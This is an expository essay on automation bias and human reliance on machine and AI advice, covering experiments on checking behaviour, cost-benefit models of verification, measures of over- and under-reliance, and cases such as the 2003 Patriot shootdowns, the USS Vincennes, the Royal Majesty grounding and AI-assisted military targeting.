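If operators become careless when automation works without incident and cautious again after it fails, they should perform worst at the first failure they meet. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that the evidence for it is mixed. Some experiments have found that operators performed unusually poorly at the first failure and then recovered, while others have found little difference between the first failure and later ones.

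The space-station experiment supports the effect, with error rates of 20% for a first failure and 5% for a second. In the 1993 flight task, however, the automated routine failed repeatedly, and people with a constant routine kept missing most of its failures.

The difference may depend partly on whether people find out that the automation has failed. In the space-station task, a student who accepts a wrong diagnosis sends the wrong repair order, sees that the alarm is still red and has to control the subsystem by hand, so the failure is difficult to overlook. A person who misses a malfunction in a monitoring task may never learn of it, and then it cannot make them more careful. The same could happen in hospitals, where a doctor who follows a wrong computer reading may not learn for weeks, or ever, that it was wrong.

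People can also learn narrowly from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that people who had experienced missed alarms in training became more careful about the alarms but no more careful about the diagnoses. Someone who has seen an aid fail in one way may remain just as vulnerable to its other faults, so "first" probably has to mean the first failure of a given kind.

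The size of the danger is also uncertain. In earlier experiments with the space-station task, the share of participants who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75%, even though the participants were engineering students with similar training doing the same kind of work. A single experiment is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many operators will follow a wrong diagnosis.

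### Why stated trust is a poor guide to checking

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, trust influences how much attention the operator moves away from the automation, and it is one of the things that change after a success or a failure. If this is right, people who say they trust an aid more should generally check it less.

Reichenbach and colleagues asked students to rate their trust in the aid before each 30-minute block and at the end. The ratings changed much as the model predicts. Without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and then dropped sharply when the aid failed. When the aid failed early, trust fell at once, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

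Students who experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted all session. By the end, the early-failure group had regained much of its trust in the aid but was still checking almost everything. The other students came to trust the aid more but did not check it significantly less.

A failure seems to have changed these students' behavior for longer than it changed their reported feelings. One explanation is that the failure taught them a routine, which they kept up after the worry behind it had faded. People can also have low expectations of an aid without being very cautious. Skitka's flight-simulator students underestimated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directives.

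The experiment may understate the link between trust and checking, because both groups opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, which left little room for trust to make a difference. Trust might have more effect on operators who have stopped checking most things. But if an airline or a hospital surveys its staff and finds that their trust in an aid closely matches its reliability, that does not show that they are checking it.

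### Bias when there is no other task

The attention view depends heavily on the finding that people monitor automation well when they have nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, dispute how far that finding extends. In their systematic review, they found automation bias among people who had only one task. The task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was complicated to verify.

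The hospital residents whose treatment decisions changed with a false computer reading of an ECG had only one tracing to interpret and no other task competing for their attention.

Lyell and Coiera suggest that the underlying cause is cognitive load, the amount of mental work a person has to do at once. Having several tasks can increase it, and so can having a single task that is difficult to check. This would explain why participants in the 1993 experiment did so well when they only had to monitor. They had to notice that something on a display was out of range, whereas a doctor checking a diagnosis has to find several pieces of information, remember them and work out whether they fit together.

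The click logs from the space-station task are consistent with this. The aided students opened 97.6% of what they needed to verify a simple fault, 93.1% for a moderately complex one and 91.1% for the most complex. They also had other tasks to do, so these figures show that complexity matters when people are busy, but not that complexity alone reduces checking.

The case for cognitive load has weaknesses. Lyell and Coiera note that few of the studies they reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so some of what those studies counted as bias may have been ordinary mistakes on hard cases. The explanation also did badly in a direct test, the experiment with medical students and simulated prescribing software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that neither interruptions nor a more complex task affected how often the students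 made omission or commission errors.

That result is also a problem for the attention view, because interruptions clearly compete for attention. The interruptions may have been too mild, or the students may have had enough time to recover from them. But the ECG results make it more likely that competing tasks are one cause of automation bias but not a requirement for it. Competing tasks explain missed failures in monitoring better than they explain why someone with a single case and time to consider it accepts a wrong diagnosis.

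## The view that relying on a good machine is reasonable

Accepting a wrong diagnosis from a machine that is nearly always right is not necessarily careless. In 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument against researchers who treated missed failures as evidence of complacency. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, and should seldom check one that almost never shows a problem. If the machine fails between checks, the operator will notice late or not at all, however sensibly they divide their time. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about how accident investigators use the word, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor design.

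### How often an operator should look

Moray and Inagaki proposed a stricter test for complacency, in which researchers first work out how often an ideal operator would look at each display, and call people complacent only if they look less often than that. People who look more often are too sceptical, and they take attention away from displays that need it more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh could not apply this test to their 1993 flight task, because they counted missed failures without recording where people looked.

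Sampling theory gives the ideal rate for checking a needle that moves continuously. If the needle swings up and down at most once a minute, an observer has to look at least twice a minute to follow it. For a machine that either works or fails, the ideal rate depends on the benefits and drawbacks of looking. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-step scale of automation, argued in 1970 that a supervisor should look again once the expected benefit of new information outweighs the drawbacks of looking.

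In a simple version of this problem, a machine fails on average once in M minutes, each minute of an unnoticed failure costs h, and each look costs k. An operator who looks every T minutes pays k/T per minute for looking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so late detection costs hT/2M per minute. The sum of the two is lowest when

T = √(2kM ÷ h)

If the machine fails on average once in 5,000 minutes, each minute of unnoticed failure causes a loss of 10 units, and each check causes a loss of 0.1 units, the operator should check every ten minutes to minimize the total loss. An operator who does this notices failures five minutes late on average. If failures are a hundred times rarer, the best interval grows to 100 minutes and the average delay to 50. An investigator who knew only about the 50-minute delay could easily mistake it for complacency.

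Real cockpits are much harder to analyse. Temperature and oil pressure tend to change together, so checking one gauge also gives some information about the other. Looking down at a gauge is riskier during landing than during cruise. Nobody knows the failure rate of a new system very precisely. How often a pilot should check one display also depends on how urgent it is to check every other display at that moment.

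*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the optimal sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the idea that people should check a reliable machine less often, and suggests that the optimum depends heavily on the costs a modeller assumes. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

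Christopher Wickens and colleagues later developed a model in which four factors influence where people look: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A flashing light is salient, so it attracts the eye. A gauge at the far end of the panel takes effort to reach, so it gets fewer looks. Expectancy is how often the operator expects new information in a given place, and value is how much that information matters to the task. An ideal observer would be guided mainly by expectancy and value, but people also respond to salience and effort. For example, they sample a row of dials closer to the ideal rate when the fastest-moving dials are in the middle than when they are at the edges. Operators may therefore neglect an automated system because its display does not stand out and is in an awkward place, even if they do not trust the system too much.

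### When a check is worth its cost

An operator with a recommendation on the screen faces a simpler choice, which is whether to check it or act on it. Checking is worthwhile when

(chance of error) × (chance that checking catches it) × (cost of a wrong decision) > cost of checking

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 units. If the check takes eight seconds and each second causes a loss of 0.3 units, because other work is waiting or a fire is spreading, it causes a loss of 2.4 units, which is more than it prevents.

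Over 100 such decisions, an operator who never checks the aid makes two errors and loses 200 units. One who always checks makes 0.4 errors on average and loses 280 units, 40 from errors and 240 from checking. If the aid is right 95% of the time, an operator loses 500 units by never checking and 340 by always checking. The losses are equal when the aid is right 97% of the time.

| | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does it pay? |
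|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right 98% of the time | 1.6 | 2.4 | No |
| Aid right 95% of the time | 4.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Aid right 95% of the time, check catches only 30% of errors | 1.5 | 2.4 | No |
| Aid right 98% of the time, wrong decision costs 1,000 | 16.0 | 2.4 | Yes |

The third row describes an operator who opens the readings but does not take them in. Opening them wastes that operator's time, although the better remedy is to read them properly. The fourth row shows why high reliability alone cannot justify skipping a check. Shutting down the healthy engine could do far more harm than a few seconds of delay, so the operator of a very reliable aid may still have good reason to check the readings.

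The rule doesn't account for the possibility that checking makes a decision worse. If checking leads operators to reject 1% of correct advice, and each of these rejections loses 100 units, the errors lose about one unit per decision with the 98% accurate aid. This reduces the value of checking from 1.6 units to about 0.6.

The chance of error should also be specific to the case. An aid that is right 98% of the time overall might be right only 80% of the time when a sensor is giving odd readings. A check is then worth 16 units, so a sensible operator would leave routine advice alone and look closely at the unusual cases. This works only if there is some sign that a case is unusual and the operator notices it.

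Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long to check rather than whether to. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. Each further minute therefore finds less than the one before. With an error rate of q, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (c − R)

Here c is the time lost to a missed error and R the time needed to repair one that the checker finds, both in minutes. Below an error rate of q₀, any checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error in written work takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to fix later if missed, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then about nine minutes for a machine that errs 5% of the time and about four minutes for one that errs 2%.

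In this model, 0.85% of finished pieces of work contain a missed error with either machine, because the person checks the better one for less time. A more accurate aid makes the work faster but no safer until its error rate falls below q₀. Staff who check a new aid less than the old one may therefore be adjusting reasonably. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows for a different pattern, in which a quick look finds the obvious errors and deeper checks, such as calculating the answer again or calling an expert, take more and more effort.

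Trusting a machine too much or too little wastes time, but trusting it too much can waste more. In Lijo's example, if the machine errs often enough, someone who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after accounting for missed errors. Someone who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so these figures are predictions about people rather than measurements.

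An operator also needs a lot of evidence to know that an aid is reliable enough. In the engine example, the break-even error rate is 3%. To be 95% confident that the aid errs less often than that, someone would have to check about 99 cases in a row without finding an error. Unchecked cases do not count, because an unnoticed error looks like a success. Few pilots will see 99 engine fires in a career, so they have to depend on the manufacturer's tests.

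### Aids too unreliable to help

In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below roughly 70%. That threshold is an average across different tasks, and for any one task it depends on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 65% of the time could still help someone who would otherwise be guessing.

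An ideal user could never do worse with an aid they can ignore, so the people who did worse must have kept using poor aids. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload, which they interpreted as people depending on the aid to save effort for their other tasks. Some of this dependence may have been sensible, since a pilot might accept more errors on the engine gauges to keep control of the aircraft. A fair test would count the results of all the tasks together.

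### Measuring reliance against the best possible use

Most research on AI advice uses a different standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes the usual requirement that people rely on an AI system when its advice is correct and not when it is incorrect. That would be a perfect outcome, but people can't follow it as a rule because they don't yet know which advice is correct.

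Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment. People over-rely if they do this more often than the rational decision maker would, and under-rely if they do it less often.

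In a hypothetical case, a doctor disagrees with an aid about 100 scans. The aid is right about 80 of them and the doctor is right about the other 20. The doctor follows the aid 80 times, choosing those cases at random, and so accepts 64 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones. Of the 20 recommendations the doctor rejects, 16 are correct. The doctor's final decisions are right for 68 of the 100 scans. By the usual standard, the doctor has over-relied 16 times and under-relied 16 times.

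If nothing in the scans or the advice indicates which recommendations are wrong, the best policy is to follow all 100 and get 80 right. The doctor, who followed only 80, relied on the advice too little. If the scans contain enough information to tell good advice from bad, a rational doctor would follow only the 80 correct recommendations and get every case right. In that case, the doctor's mistake was following some of the incorrect recommendations and rejecting some of the correct ones.

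Guo and colleagues separate these two problems with the formulas

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

R is the best score possible with the available information, Rₘ is the best score possible at the person's own level of reliance, and B is the person's actual score. Δ is R minus the score from always following the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. When the scans are informative, R and Rₘ are both 100, B is 68 and Δ is 20. The reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 1.6, so this doctor needs a better way to recognise bad advice, and urging them to trust the aid less would be the wrong remedy.

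This measure also depends on what researchers assume people know. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate, before and after seeing an AI recommendation, the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21. They collected 60,252 pairs of estimates. The researchers point out that if people don't know how reliable the advice is, there is no single correct amount to change their estimates. Participants, including those told how accurate the AI was, changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief.

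### Rejecting good advice

People often reject good advice from machines, which is evidence against the claim that they generally trust machines too much. Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of automation "disuse" and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers who overlook how rare a danger is can build a system whose alarms are mostly false. Suppose one flight in 100,000 has an engine fire, and a detector catches every fire but also sounds falsely on one flight in 10,000. The detector is right on 99.99% of flights, yet 10 of every 11 alarms are false. A pilot is therefore right to doubt the alarm, but should still check because a fire is so serious.

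People also underuse good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present using an aid that also reported its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the trials and it favoured neither answer. Yet people using it did little better than the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would predict, and much worse than pairs of human collaborators.

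In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI system's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. On statements the AI rated at 50%, they did better than chance, with 62% accuracy. But they would have done better to follow the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

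The same participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. This roughly follows the cost-benefit rule, though a researcher who measured only time could have reported it as automation bias. The participants were still giving the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

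Professionals make a similar mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

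Someone who gives useful advice too little weight should still gain something from it, so too little trust cannot explain the harm. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. They were therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. A person can undervalue a machine in general and still be misled by it in a particular case.

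None of these people faced the time pressure of a crew with an engine fire. Participants in the fact-checking experiment could search the web, and the radiologists had no explicit time limit. The results show that relying too much on machines is not a universal human tendency, but they are weaker evidence about what people do when they must respond to an alarm immediately.

### Whether operators check less than they should

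Manzey's group answered Moray and Inagaki by comparing the number of readings people opened in the space-station task with the number needed to verify each diagnosis, and found that people opened fewer than needed. This is better than counting missed failures because it measures behavior rather than outcomes. But it uses a complete check as the standard and ignores the time that check takes. By the cost-benefit rule, an operator with other work to do may be right to stop before the last reading. To show that people checked too little, the researchers would also have to estimate how much time each reading took from other work and how much it improved the chance of catching an error.

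Other experiments give better evidence that people sometimes check less than is reasonable. The undergraduates in the 1999 flight-simulator experiment thought that their aid's directives were wrong about 18% of the time, and they knew that the gauges were always accurate. By their own estimate, checking the gauge was worthwhile unless it did more than 18% as much harm as a wrong response. They still followed most of the wrong directives, although a quick look before each response would probably have been better. The experiment did not assign a penalty to a wrong response or to a moment away from the joystick, so this conclusion is likely rather than certain.

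The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message are harder to defend, because their own description of safe practice implied that the message was worth checking.

If people weigh the risks and benefits of relying on a machine, they should also become harder to mislead as the stakes rise. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with wrong AI advice. When nothing was at stake, access to the advice reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Adding stakes did not significantly change that loss (the difference was 1.5 points), but it did reduce how much the advice inflated people's confidence. This is evidence against the idea that people fully adjust their reliance to the stakes, but it is not decisive, because people who have no good way to check an answer cannot protect themselves by trying harder.

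### Reasonable for the operator and unsafe for the system

The result of the cost-benefit rule depends on whose costs it includes. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, a check is worth four units to everyone concerned combined and costs 2.4. If the operator bears only half of the cost of a wrong decision but all of the cost of checking, the check is worth two units to the operator, who will reasonably skip it. Lijo notes that the person harmed by a missed error is often not the one who missed it. Pilots share their passengers' danger, but doctors do not share their patients', and missile crews do not share the danger to a friendly aircraft they fire on.

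Employers can make the difference larger. If a hospital measures how many scans a radiologist reads per hour and rarely traces a missed tumour to the person who missed it, checking the aid lowers the radiologist's measured rate every day, while an error almost never has consequences for them. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whom Aerossurance cites, suggests that investigators replace the word "complacency" with two more specific possibilities: the person did not perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. Better information about the aid's reliability may help a radiologist who did not perceive the risk, but if the radiologist accepted it, the hospital would have to change what it rewards.

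A further problem arises when designers count on the operator as a safeguard. If an aid errs 2% of the time and the operator always checks it and catches 80% of its errors, 0.4% of decisions will be wrong. If the operator finds that checking is not worthwhile and stops, 2% will be wrong, five times as many as the designers expected. The operator may have judged correctly, but the designers were wrong to count on a check that an operator in that job had good reason to skip.

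## The view that the system sets its operator up to fail

Some researchers think it is a mistake to start with the operator who accepts a machine's wrong answer. In their view, the machine's designers, the crew's trainers and the commanders who wrote the orders all contributed to the error before the operator did. If those people left the operator a task that hardly anyone could do well, saying that the operator trusted the machine too much explains little.

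### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study accidents in complex systems, argued against the word "complacency" in two papers in 2002 and 2004. In the second, *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency sounds like an explanation only because everyone recognises it. If a crew misses a failing engine and an investigator calls them complacent with no other evidence, the investigator has only renamed the outcome. Defining complacency as overconfidence or poor vigilance just adds another term that needs explaining. Nobody can prove the claim wrong, because almost anything a crew did before an accident can look complacent afterwards.

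Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload separately from the outcome and use them to predict performance. The click logs from Manzey's space-station task are a good example of such a measure, because they distinguished students who skipped the checks from those who made them and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

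The reply is convincing for laboratory research. But accident investigators rarely have a record of where the crew looked, and without one, Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of the term "complacency" often still applies.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the control of industrial plants, described how designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide the practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator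 training.

If designers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can in the time available, the operator cannot repeat its reasoning to check it and can only judge whether the answer looks plausible.

### Distance and responsibility

An interface may also change how responsible its user feels. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that it can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm their actions cause. The operator may feel that the computer is in charge or, as in social loafing, that it shares the blame. Cummings was most concerned about weapons that people can redirect from a thousand miles away through an interface that resembles a video game.

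Part of the evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was out of contact. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. When the victim was just in the same room, 60% refused. These experiments show that distance from a victim matters, but a person gave the orders, so they provide little evidence about whether a computer's advice creates distance. Cummings also cites a more relevant experiment from 2000, in which Skitka and colleagues found that people using an aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to justify their performance.

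### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Cummings used the Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, as an example of these problems. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March local time, which is why accounts differ on the date. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic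 identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no reply, and the crew fired.

The battery's crew had few ways to discover the mistake. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The battery could not send a second, unencrypted type of query because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wide picture of the airspace.

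The Patriot crew would have done best to wait, because the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not focused on recognising false alarms. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than the known threat from Iraq.

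Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The inquiry, which had witness statements from both countries, put it at about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. Cummings writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but misdates the war to 2004.

The difference matters because Patriot's operator has a different job in each mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also reports that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. One minute is therefore the more credible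 figure for the Tornado, though the ten seconds may refer to a shorter part of the same sequence.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found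 a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command gave a somewhat different explanation in its summary. It said that the battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the command centre had then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.

Neither shootdown is a clear example of automation bias, though researchers often cite both as such. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, but the main evidence they could obtain, the missing IFF reply, agreed with it. The crew's error would probably not count under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, which requires contrary evidence to be present. By Hawley's account, the director in the F/A-18 case did not mean to fire. The director had either forgotten or never known what the order would do in that mode, which is a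 failure to understand the machine rather than a decision to defer to it.

### Who was responsible for the Patriot errors

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the routing of aircraft. None of the eight was an individual's carelessness. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command also found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

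Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, at first saw a problem with the operators. He worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the study.

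Hawley did find automation bias, but traced it to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without testing whether operators could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and relied on less experienced people. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

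The crews lacked skills much like those Bainbridge had expected automation to erode. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills for keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

A 2006 test of new Patriot software provides better evidence that the operators of 2003 were not unusually careless. Different crews used a version meant to correct many of the problems, yet they still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley adds that these crews had also been inadequately trained, so the test cannot separate the effects of design and training.

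Hawley has a personal stake in this explanation because he warned the Army in a 1992 paper about using Patriot in automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached similar conclusions. It described a "largely automatic" operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control.

More human control would not suit every threat. Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile attack can move too quickly for people to direct each step, and that a large one could overwhelm a crew who tried. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one.

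### The Navy's different approach

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot and can also fire by itself, but the Navy gives people a larger part in the system's decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe several trained sailors working together to identify a contact, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

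The contrast with the Army is less sharp than it first appears, because the same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. An Aegis crew following that rule might have fired on the Tornado too.

Human judgement also failed aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The Aegis system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. Relying on the system's data could have prevented the disaster.

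*Machine Failing* (2024), an analysis of military software accidents, traces the misreading to the display. The display gave the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and lost. Another possible cause is that the system had reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land, and the crew may have received that aircraft's altitude when they asked about the old number. The Navy's 153-page investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

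Errors of this kind have continued. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that another Navy cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both airmen ejected safely. A few accidents in each service can't establish whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, but they show that giving people more of the decision introduces its own errors.

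### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 34 hours to notice that their navigation system had failed, so time pressure cannot excuse them. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. It gave a brief alarm and then displayed the change in a few small letters. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. None of the roughly 1,500 people on board was injured.

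The officers checked their position regularly, but they used the same faulty receiver each time. They did not compare its readings with those of a separate radio navigation system on the bridge, which would have revealed the error. They also discounted other signs. One officer failed to see an expected buoy but told the captain that it had been sighted.

The Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. This division of blame seems fair, because the design hid the failure, but the officers, unlike those who shot down the Tornado, had independent evidence available and plenty of time to use it.

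### How long people spend reviewing AI-generated targets

Journalists and researchers have asked whether military staff have enough time to review targets that AI helps to find. The dispute began in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and the Guardian published testimony from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. One officer described spending "20 seconds for each target" and reviewing dozens a day (UPI, 2024).

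By the officers' account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. They said officers knew it was only about 90% accurate but usually checked only that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) summarised these claims but could not verify them. If they are correct and the 90% applies to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

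The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description. In a reply to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. A spokesman told reporters that an intelligence officer and a field commander must also approve every target, and that the commander decides separately whether to attack.

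Both accounts could be partly true, since the IDF described what its rules require and the officers gave their own account of what they did. The 20 seconds may also cover just one stage of a longer process. The IDF did not say in its reply how long a typical review takes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the legal blog Opinio Juris, points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

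Even if the reviews were as short as the officers claim, overtrust would be only one possible explanation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. An officer under such pressure may skip a check without believing the machine is right. Cummings's moral buffer is also more plausible here than in the Patriot cases, since these officers were approving names on a list, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them.

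The same question arose in the United States during its 2026 war with Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. By then, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in under two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

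Cooper was talking about sifting data, not about the length of human review. Faster sifting could give people more time to check each target, or it could bring them more targets than they can check. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, report that a US Army unit using the AI-enabled Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had required about 2,000 in 2003. That figure doesn't show whether people had more time for each target either, because it doesn't show which parts of the work the software took over.

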